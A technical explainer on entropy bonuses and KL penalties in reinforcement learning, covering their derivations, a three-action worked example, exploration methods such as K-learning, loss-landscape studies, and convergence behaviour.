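# Entropy and KL regularisation in reinforcement learning: exploration, convergence and collapse

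## What are an entropy bonus and a KL penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more. The basic objective contains only reward, but practitioners often add a regulariser, a term that restrains how training changes the program. An entropy bonus raises the objective in proportion to how random the program's choices are. A KL penalty lowers it in proportion to how far those choices have moved from those of another policy. (KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the measure in 1951.) Entropy bonuses are familiar from games and robot control. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation, as of 2026, for training language models on human judgements.

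### States, actions and the policy gradient

In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) describe the standard setting as a loop. At each time step, an agent (the learning program) receives a state s, which is what it can observe of its situation, and selects an action a. The environment returns a reward r and the next state. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted. The value V(s) is the policy's average return from state s, and Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state.

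Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly. After an action, the algorithm shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable, multiplied by an estimate of the action's advantage, so a better-than-average action becomes more likely and a worse-than-average one less so. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write this out for the simplest case, a problem with one step and one adjustable score per action. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The gradient for the score of action a is then

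π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy picks each a third of the time. The average is 0.667 and the advantages are 0.333, 0.233 and −0.567, so a small update raises the first two scores and lowers the third. The factor π(a) matters too. An action that the policy almost never takes gets only a small push, however good it is.

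A language model fits the same scheme. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats the next token (a word, a piece of a word or, in that paper, a musical note) as the action and everything generated so far as the state. The transition is not random, because the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. The reward often arrives once, when the response is complete, so the whole response y to a prompt x can also be treated as a single action in a one-step problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) writes its objective this way. This one-step description is why results for one-step problems carry over to language models so easily.

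### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when one action is certain. With K actions it is highest, at log K, when all are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats: three equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, could reach at most 10.8.

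For language models, it matters which entropy a researcher reports. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: the entropy of the next token, the entropy of the whole response, which accumulates token entropies along the way, and the entropy over final answers. Training logs commonly plot the average token entropy. This can be high even when the model always reaches the same answer, because the model can word that answer in many ways. Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations, which can still be wrong.

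KL divergence compares two distributions over the same actions:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The KL divergence KL(π‖ρ) is the average of log(π/ρ) over samples from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value. For example, if π gives two actions probability 0.5 each and ρ gives them 0.99 and 0.01, then KL(π‖ρ) is 1.61 nats and KL(ρ‖π) is 0.64 nats. The first is larger because half of the samples from π are an action that ρ rarely takes.

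Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy being trained, π, and penalises it for doing things that π_ref, the reference policy it is compared with, would rarely do. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy and penalises π for rarely doing things that the reference often does. Lambert uses these names, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward KL, so it is safer to rely on the formula than on the name.

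### The two objectives

For a one-step problem the regularised objectives are

entropy bonus: E[r] + τ H(π)

KL penalty: E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward under π. The weight τ is the temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, point out that the ordinary objective returns as the temperature goes to zero. The weight β fixes how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) puts it. The letters vary a good deal between papers. Mnih and colleagues use β for the weight on entropy, Haarnoja and colleagues use α, and some authors put τ in front of a KL term.

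To apply the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues subtract β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled response. The log-ratio can be negative for a single response, but its average over samples from π is exactly the KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual token-level arrangement, in which the policy receives a penalty term at each token and the score for the whole response at the end.

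There are two ways to add an entropy bonus, and they differ when an episode has many steps. Mnih and colleagues add only the gradient of the entropy in the current state. Haarnoja and colleagues add entropy to the return itself, so an action also gets credit for leading to states where the agent can stay random without losing much reward. In a one-step problem, the two methods are equivalent because there are no later states.

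An entropy bonus rewards randomness, but it carries a minus sign in most software, which minimises a loss instead of maximising an objective. A few recent methods instead encourage lower entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a language model with no external reward, reinforcing the outputs in which the model is most confident, and reports better reasoning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) lowers token entropy directly, by gradient descent on the formula for H above. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) works out that combining a reward for confidence with a KL penalty makes responses more likely if the model's token probabilities in them were already sharply peaked. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks whose answers a program can check.) *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a study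 of supervised training on verified demonstrations, adds a term that lowers entropy, although most people use the name in its title for the entropy bonus.

Explicit entropy bonuses are also less standard in language-model training than in control. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without them.

### The policy that each objective favours

In a one-step problem with known rewards, both objectives have an exact solution, the target distribution. The derivation in Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, takes a few lines and starts from a guess. Define

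π_target(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms,

log π_target(a) = log π_ref(a) + r(a)/β − log Z

Now substitute this into the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the target:

KL(π‖π_target) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z

Multiply by β and rearrange:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_target)

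The left side is the KL-penalised objective. On the right, β log Z does not depend on π, so a policy maximises the objective by making the last term zero, which only π = π_target does. The guess was therefore right, and the solution is unique. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its reverse KL divergence from the target. Training under a KL penalty therefore amounts to minimising this divergence, a point that Lambert develops at length.

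The entropy bonus needs no second derivation. Let the reference be the uniform policy, which gives each of K actions probability 1/K. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log K = log K − H(π)

Penalising this divergence with weight τ is the same as adding τ H(π) and subtracting the constant τ log K, and a constant has no influence on which policy is best. An entropy bonus is thus a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Its target distribution is the one above with the reference cancelled out:

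π_target(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, which is where the term "temperature" comes from. Schulman and colleagues show that the same form holds in each state of a problem with many steps, with r(a) replaced by an action value that includes future penalties.

The relation runs the other way as well. Every reverse KL penalty has an entropy bonus inside it:

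−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(a)]

The second part is an extra reward for actions that the reference finds likely. Ziegler and colleagues were referring to the first part when they wrote that their penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus". Jaques and colleagues consider what happens without this entropy term. If the algorithm adds only the reference's log-probability to the reward, the best policy is deterministic and always takes the action with the highest combined score. Restoring the entropy term makes the best policy random again, which is what someone generating melodies needs.

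For a language model, nobody can compute the target directly, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. Even the shortest responses in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments were 24 tokens long, which allows roughly 10^113 different responses to each prompt. Training instead approaches the target by sampling and gradient steps, and how fast it does so is a separate matter from what the target is.

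### An example with three actions

Mei and colleagues illustrate their theory with three actions whose rewards are (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). They start training from an unfavourable policy, (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), which nearly always takes the worst action. Here the same policy also serves as the reference for the KL penalty. The table gives the optimum under each objective.

| Objective | Action 1 (pays 1.0) | Action 2 (pays 0.9) | Action 3 (pays 0.1) | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
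|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0001 | 0.973 | 0.583 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 0.433 | 0.391 | 0.176 | 0.803 | 1.035 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.645 | 0.004 | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.203 | 0.439 |
| The reference itself | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.149 | 0.254 |

At τ = 0.1 the entropy bonus leaves a sensible policy that mostly takes the best action, often takes the near-equal second, and rarely takes the third. It loses under 3% of the available reward. At τ = 1 the temperature equals the largest reward, so the policy spends more than a sixth of its time on an almost worthless action, and the average reward falls by a fifth. There is no natural value for τ, because its effect depends on the size of the differences in reward. An entropy bonus flattens the policy, but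 a better action always keeps a higher probability than a worse one.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. At β = 0.1 the second-best action wins, with 0.645 against 0.351, because the reference made it five times as likely as the best action to begin with. Some arithmetic on the objective shows why. A policy that always took action 1 would earn 1.0 and pay a penalty of 0.1 × log 100 = 0.461, for a net 0.539. Always taking action 2 earns 0.9 less 0.1 × log 20 = 0.300, for a net 0.600. The mixture in the table does better than either, at 0.644. In general action a ends up more likely than action b only if

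r(a) − r(b) > β log( π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) )

Here the reward gap is 0.1 and the logarithm is ln 5, so action 1 is more probable than action 2 only when β is below about 0.062. Above that value, the policy that exactly maximises the objective favours action 2, so this preference is not a training failure.

By the same formula, the target gives an action zero probability if the reference does, however high the action's reward. Because the reward is inside an exponential, a small weight also makes the optimum nearly deterministic unless the best actions are tied. A policy can therefore lose diversity even when the optimiser works correctly.

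*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses both terms together in a game between one model that plants errors in mathematical reasoning and another that learns to spot them. With both terms, the optimum for a one-step problem is proportional to π_ref(a) raised to the power β/(β+τ), times exp(r(a)/(β+τ)). The entropy bonus flattens the reference and reduces the reward's influence. With both weights at 0.1, the example gives (0.406, 0.550, 0.044). Action 2 is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin, and action 3 regains some of the probability it had lost.

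### A short history

The entropy bonus goes back to *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991), in which Williams and Peng added a strategy of maximising entropy to one variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. They found that this variant did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks. Mnih and colleagues used the bonus in A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and reported that it improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on poor deterministic policies. Two years later, Haarnoja and colleagues made entropy part of the goal itself in soft actor-critic, which they tested on simulated robots, including a humanoid with a 21-dimensional action space. KL penalties came from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy.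 Jaques and colleagues, who trace KL control to work by Todorov in 2007, applied it to generative models. They used rules of music theory to improve a network that had learned melodies from data, while the penalty kept the network close to what it had learned. Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model, a network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer, and applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. This combination of a reward model and a KL penalty is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where most people now encounter KL penalties.

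### What the penalty pulls toward

The formula does not specify π_ref, and researchers have used very different policies for it. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues noted that one earlier method penalised divergence from the previous iteration's policy and another penalised divergence from a uniform policy, while their own method penalised divergence from a model trained on data.

One choice of reference is the previous policy. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Taricco (2026) writes the update so that each new policy is the old one reweighted by the exponential of the advantage. The reference then moves with the policy, so the penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't determine where the policy ends up. In the three-action example, one round at β = 0.1 gives the policy in the table, (0.351, 0.645, 0.004). A second round, with that policy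 as the reference, gives (0.596, 0.404, 0.000). The best action is now more likely than the second action, and further rounds push its probability toward 1.

When the reference is a fixed starting model, the target is fixed too, and more training only brings the policy closer to (0.351, 0.645, 0.004). Lambert notes that this model is most often the one already trained to follow instructions. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because they had trained their reward model on the starting model's text and had little reason to trust its scores on very different text.

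The third possibility is a behaviour that someone has chosen because it is wanted, such as the conduct of an expert. The policy behind a dataset does not always meet that description. Taricco describes offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record without trying things out, and a KL constraint keeps it near the policy that produced the record. The constraint is meant to avoid actions whose value cannot be estimated from the data, and the recorded behaviour may be quite poor. The same reference can also serve two purposes. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, people judged only whether a passage sounded positive or vivid. The researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they partly wanted the starting model's behaviour for its own sake. The penalty works the same way whether or not anyone had a reason for the reference's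 preferences. In the example, it favours action 2 over action 1 because the reference did.

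## Does an entropy bonus make an agent explore better?

Mnih and colleagues credited the entropy bonus in A3C with better exploration, and many later papers give the same reason for using one. A policy-gradient agent learns only from actions that its own policy samples, so a policy that becomes deterministic too early stops producing new information. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They point out that training a policy means optimising an objective, so a bonus can help only by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the objective's shape. If the change in shape explains the benefit, the bonus should help even when the agent has nothing left to discover. Experiments support this explanation in some environments. Where discovery is the main difficulty, an entropy bonus alone helps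 very little.

### Random action and directed exploration

Suppose an agent faces a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each. One action leads to the next step, and the other leads to a dead end, where the agent spends its remaining steps choosing between two actions that do nothing. The only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that chooses at random reaches it with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in a million tries.

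An entropy bonus cannot improve these odds. Until the agent finds the reward, no action has earned more than any other, and the policy with the highest entropy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step. Researchers usually add a small penalty for moving on, which makes the agent less likely to do so. If the probability of moving on falls to 0.45, the agent reaches the end about once in 8.6 million tries. The bonus still helps, because an agent trained on reward alone would learn from the penalties to stop moving on altogether.

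An agent that acts at random ignores what it has already tried. After a thousand tries it has seen the first dead end about 500 times and has probably never got much beyond the tenth step, yet it chooses actions with the same probabilities in both places. In directed exploration, the agent uses its past experience to head for the parts of the environment it knows least about, for as many steps as it takes to get there.

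To do this, an agent needs a measure of its own ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains the term with a biased coin. Someone who keeps flipping the coin grows more certain of its bias, but the next flip stays just as random. Only uncertainty about the bias is a reason to gather more data. Policy entropy instead measures how randomly the agent chooses actions. It can be high in a state the agent has visited a million times and low in one it has seen once.

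### What the "RL as inference" view leaves out

A popular line of theory, "RL as inference", derives the entropy bonus from probability theory. It treats the optimality of a behaviour as a random event whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the total reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent probably took, given that its behaviour was optimal. In a deterministic environment, the result is the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. The policy's randomness therefore looks like a rational response to uncertainty.

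In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the probabilities an agent with an entropy bonus gives its actions need not resemble the chance, given the data so far, that each action is the best one. The calculation uses only the agent's average estimate of each reward, so an estimate based on a thousand trials counts as much as a guess.

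The simplest test is a one-step problem with N actions, where only action 2 has an unknown reward. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N give slightly less (0.999 in the experiment). Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and one try reveals which. The test measures regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. The best plan is to try action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent has lost nothing. If it is −2, the agent loses 3 once and then switches to action 1, so the average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possible version of the environment from the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action for that version. Its average regret here is 2.

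Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm of the inference school, does much worse on this problem. It learns action values that include the entropy bonus and samples actions from the Boltzmann distribution over those values. The average payoff of action 2 is 0, against about 1 for each of the others, so the policy rarely takes the one action worth investigating. With ten actions, it picks action 2 about once in 25 tries at τ = 1 and about once in 200,000 at τ = 0.1. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point, because even choosing completely at random gives a regret that grows in proportion to the number of actions.

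O'Donoghue and colleagues then used DeepSea, which lays out the chain problem as an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. In versions small enough to store in a table, Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the tables with small neural networks.

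They also ran the neural versions on bsuite, a collection of diagnostic tasks. Soft Q-learning did markedly worse on the tasks that tested exploration, and also did worse on some basic tasks, including a simple choice among actions with different payoffs. O'Donoghue and colleagues suspect that the temperature they had tuned for DeepSea caused too many random actions on tasks with more actions. They accept, though, that soft Q-learning and its relatives can perform extremely well where efficient exploration is not the bottleneck.

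### K-learning and its successors

The repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend is K-learning, which comes from the 2018 paper. It keeps the Boltzmann policy but changes the values that go into it:

K(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + σ² / (2τ(n(s,a) + 1)) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(K(s,a)/τ)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, σ scales the uncertainty, and the last term of the first line averages over possible next states. Without the middle term, this is soft Q-learning. The middle term makes an action more attractive when the agent has rarely tried it. Because the values of earlier states depend on V, an untried action 15 steps away also makes the first step towards it more attractive.

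K-learning pairs the entropy term with a bonus for what the agent does not know, and the user no longer picks a constant temperature. O'Donoghue either lowers the temperature on a schedule, roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t episodes, or solves an optimisation problem for the best value. He proves that under both methods regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. On the problem with one unknown action, K-learning's regret is at most 2.2 regardless of the number of actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues work through a case in which the best initial temperature is about 0.098 and the agent first chooses action 2 with probability 0.94. Once the agent has seen the payoff, the best temperature drops to zero and it takes the best action. K-learning also did about as well as Thompson sampling on DeepSea.

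Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) show in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* that the agent's uncertainty also has to be consistent from one step to the next. In their version of the chain, the last state pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only two plans can be optimal, leaving at once or going all the way, because no possible version of the environment rewards stopping partway. At every state, the probability that moving on is the best action is therefore one half. An agent that samples from this probability afresh at each step moves on only half the time, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end of a chain of length L, as soft Q-learning does.

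Tarbouriech and colleagues argue that the right quantity is the probability that an optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. An agent that follows this probability keeps going once it has moved on, because moving on made sense only if the end was worth reaching. It reaches the end in two episodes on average. Computing the probability exactly is usually infeasible, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR, which reaches the end in the first episode. VAPOR also has an entropy term, but with a separate temperature for each state and action, which is high where the agent is uncertain and falls as it learns.

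*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adapted K-learning to neural policies, using disagreement among an ensemble of reward-predicting networks to estimate uncertainty. Within 100,000 episodes of DeepSea, a plain actor-critic (a policy-gradient agent that also learns a value function) got stuck at a depth of about 14. The same agent with a simple uncertainty bonus but no entropy bonus reached about 50. The full method, with an uncertainty bonus, an entropy bonus and a temperature that balances them, solved depth 100.

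The differences are smaller on ordinary games, because in many of them an agent acting at random soon finds some reward, which DeepSea is designed to prevent. On the 57-game Atari benchmark, O'Donoghue's method matched the best median score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about 1.8 times fewer frames. A simplified VAPOR needed about 1.5 times fewer frames than an agent with a fixed bonus and about 2 times fewer than one with no bonus.

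*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) rewards the agent with a weighted average of estimated reward and uncertainty, (1 − p) × estimated reward + p × uncertainty, where p is the current uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. Most methods instead add an uncertainty bonus to the full estimated reward, even when the estimate is unreliable. An EUBRL agent mostly ignores its reward estimates early on and mostly follows them later. Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of starting beliefs, EUBRL is close to the best possible in both regret and the number of steps on which the agent acts poorly. In Loop, a small test problem, EUBRL collected an average return of 395 over 1,000 steps, against 233 for a similar Bayesian agent without an uncertainty bonus.

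Thompson sampling scaled badly on DeepSea in Ma and Lee's experiments, although it had done well in O'Donoghue and colleagues' tests. Ma and Lee suspect that it drew new samples from its beliefs too often. They also prove that EUBRL can fail forever if its starting beliefs are confident but wrong, because the agent doesn't explore what it is already certain about. All of their experiments use environments small enough for exact planning. Getting good uncertainty estimates from large neural networks remains an open problem, which is a large part of why the crude entropy bonus is still used.

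### An easier objective to climb

A small experiment by Ahmed and colleagues best separates the two explanations. They placed an agent in the top-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid with rewards in two other corners. Going right leads to the smaller reward and going down leads to the larger. They computed the policy gradient exactly from the rules of the grid instead of estimating it from sampled episodes, so the gradient had no noise and the agent did not have to find the larger reward by chance to learn from it.

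About 25% of random starting points still ended at the smaller reward. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing its weight cut that share to zero. The gradient already took account of every possible path, so better information cannot explain the improvement.

To see what the bonus had changed, they took two trained policies, each nearly certain to go to a different reward, and evaluated the objective along the straight line between their parameters, (1 − w)θ₁ + wθ₂ for values of w from 0 to 1. Without a bonus, the two solutions lay in flat regions separated by a sharp valley of poor policies. With the bonus and a policy forced to keep some randomness, a smooth path replaced the valley and in some cases rose all the way to the better solution.

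A single line can mislead, since a path that bends might avoid the valley. The second test therefore looks in many directions from one point. It picks a random direction d, takes a small step of size c forwards and another backwards, and records the changes in the objective, Δ₊ and Δ₋. If the objective is roughly quadratic nearby,

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2c ∇O·d

Δ₊ + Δ₋ = c² dᵀHd

where O is the objective, ∇O its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives. The difference thus gives the slope in that direction and the sum gives the curvature. At the worse solution the slope was negligible, the curvature was slightly negative, and no sampled direction led upwards. With an entropy bonus, many directions did.

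The flatness comes from the factor π(a) in the softmax gradient. A policy that almost always goes right gets almost no push towards going down, even from an exact gradient. An agent that learns from samples also almost never sees what going down would bring, because it almost never tries it. The two explanations overlap here, since keeping the probabilities away from zero fixes both problems. But this doesn't direct the agent's exploration, and in a long chain the probability of taking 20 particular actions in a row is still tiny, even if each has a moderate probability.

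### Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah

Ahmed and colleagues then trained policies to move three simulated bodies forwards: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker, which has two, and HalfCheetah, a flat running animal. The policies drew continuous actions from a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the state. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, so they fixed the standard deviation at various values instead of adding a bonus. They used large batches to reduce noise and removed the randomness from the actions when measuring performance.

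In Hopper and Walker, policies with a standard deviation above 0.1 learned faster than those at 0.1 and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times as high. In HalfCheetah they also learned faster at first, but the effect was weaker and depended more on the random seed, and every setting ended with a similar reward.

The shape of the objective differed in the same way. In Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate at a policy standard deviation of 1 was ten times the best rate at 0.1. In Hopper, the curvature along the direction of improvement varied much less during high-entropy training than during low-entropy training, which lets a single large step size work throughout. In HalfCheetah, entropy made little difference to this variation. At one poor Hopper solution, about 85% of random directions curved detectably downwards when the policy was deterministic. At a standard deviation of 1, nearly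 all of the curvature was indistinguishable from noise, and the objective rose all the way along a straight line to a much better solution. The researchers found similar lines for some other pairs of solutions in Hopper and Walker but for none in HalfCheetah.

These runs are weaker evidence than the grid. Each setting had only five seeds, and sampling random directions can miss the ones that improve the objective when there are only a few among thousands of dimensions. A wider distribution also changes which states the agent visits as well as the shape of the objective, so exploration could still account for some of the gain. Ahmed and colleagues say that the learning curves in Hopper and Walker fit the usual view, but they count HalfCheetah against it because its least random policies ended up no worse. Despite the weaknesses of these runs, the dependence on the environment is hard to dismiss.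 HalfCheetah has much the same mechanics as the other two, and researchers who tested only Hopper and Walker would have drawn a more general conclusion about entropy.

### Setting the temperature automatically

An entropy bonus that helps in one environment can be useless or harmful in another, partly because rewards differ in scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature τ by ten. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a study of underwater robots, describes how users of the first version of soft actor-critic in effect set the temperature by rescaling the reward. The same τ also has less influence as training proceeds, because a better policy collects larger returns.

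*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaces the fixed temperature with a target for entropy. The agent maximises reward subject to the constraint that its average entropy is at least H̄. The average matters, since the policy can be precise in some states if it is random enough in others. In constrained optimisation, a multiplier acts as the price of breaking a constraint, and here the multiplier is the temperature. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the loss that the algorithm minimises to adjust it, which simplifies to

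J(τ) = τ (H(π) − H̄)

Gradient descent on J lowers the temperature when entropy is above the target, and raises it when entropy is below the target until the policy spreads out again.

The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, which was −18 for the underwater robot. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, so −1 per dimension corresponds to a width of about 0.37, or about 18% of the range if each action can vary from −1 to 1.

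Tuning by target removes the dependence on reward scale, but someone still has to decide how random the policy should be, and the best level may change during training. The algorithm in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target over time. Like the decaying bonus in the grid, this keeps the benefit of randomness early on without leaving the final policy needlessly random. The adjustment does not take into account what the agent has seen, so it does not make exploration directed.

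### When randomness is cheap

Soft actor-critic counts future entropy as part of the return, so it can draw an agent to states where its actions no longer matter. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, and its reward is 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 otherwise. In the bad state its reward is −1 whatever it picks.

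An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. With a temperature of 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of the integral of exp(reward) over all actions. If we ignore a slight discount, the good state has a value of log(0.2 × e) = −0.61, because only a narrow band of actions is useful there. The bad state has a value of log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31, because the agent can act completely at random there. The policy that exactly maximises the objective therefore goes to the bad state 58% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this problem, its policy settled in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, a common policy-gradient method that they ran without entropy in the return, learned the right choice.

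More exploration would not help, because the agent has already converged on the policy that is optimal under its objective. Lowering the temperature τ below about 0.87 would help, because the same arithmetic then gives the good state the higher value. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that adding states to a decision problem can make the optimal policy with the entropy bonus arbitrary at a chosen state, even the worst possible, without changing the policy that maximises reward alone. The theorem shows that such traps can exist, but not how common they are.

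Their practical example is a quadrotor drone that has to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with simplified physics but always failed with more realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to moments when only a very narrow range of actions keeps the drone under control. The two algorithms differ in more than their entropy terms, so the comparison alone does not prove that the entropy bonus caused the failure, though the result is consistent with the toy example. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that entropy bonuses are unsuitable for control in general.

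The attraction to states where the agent can act randomly at little loss of reward can even help it explore by accident. Suppose that the dead ends in the 20-step chain ended the episode, so that the agent had to move on to keep choosing. With no penalties, the policy with the highest total entropy would make all 21 possible episodes equally likely, and the agent would reach the end about once in 21 tries. It would move along the chain to reach more choices, even if it already knew that the end was empty. A bonus for entropy in the current state alone, as in A3C, does not attract the agent to later choices, so it does not help in this way.

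### Robustness to changed conditions

A policy that stays random may also cope better when the environment changes after training. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated agents to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained on reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with an entropy term had learned many routes and often got past it.

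Their theory makes this precise with an adversary who changes the environment to hurt the agent, within a budget. One theorem shows that the entropy-regularised return equals the worst ordinary return over a set of reward functions that are not too much lower than the original. Another shows that training with an entropy term can guarantee a minimum level of performance when the adversary changes how the environment responds to actions. Here the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes. Since the budget applies on average, the adversary may make a few large changes or many small ones.

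The second guarantee applies to a different reward from the one the agent trains on. To be robust for a positive reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which is log r divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state given the current state and action. The entropy term favours places where the environment is already unpredictable, which leaves the adversary less to exploit. Computing it requires knowledge of how the environment behaves, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine do not claim that this is the best way to get robust policies, and they find robustness only at relatively large temperatures. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a large temperature also makes the bad state more attractive than the good one.

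## Does an entropy bonus speed up convergence?

Ahmed and colleagues' grid experiment mostly examined where training with an entropy bonus ends up. Theorists have since worked out how fast it gets there in problems small enough to give every action in every state its own adjustable score. With the ordinary policy gradient, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. With a bonus it shrinks exponentially, but the error is then the distance from the best regularised policy, which differs slightly from the policy that earns the most reward. When only reward is measured, the bonus helps much less, and with a better optimiser it can even slow convergence.

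### The plateau

The three-action problem with rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) comes from an experiment by Mei and colleagues, who trained a softmax policy on it with exact gradients, no entropy bonus and a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each update) of 0.4. Starting from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), which swaps the probabilities of the two good actions, it first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

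The gradient formula, π(a) · (r(a) − r̄), explains the difference. At the second starting point, the average reward r̄ is 0.149. The gradient for the score of action 1 is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, and for action 2 it is 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376. Action 1 has the larger advantage, but the score of action 2 rises more than four times as fast because the policy takes it five times as often. Action 2 therefore gains most of the probability that action 3 loses. As the average reward climbs towards 0.9, the advantage of action 1 falls towards 0.1, and its gradient is that small advantage multiplied by a tiny probability.

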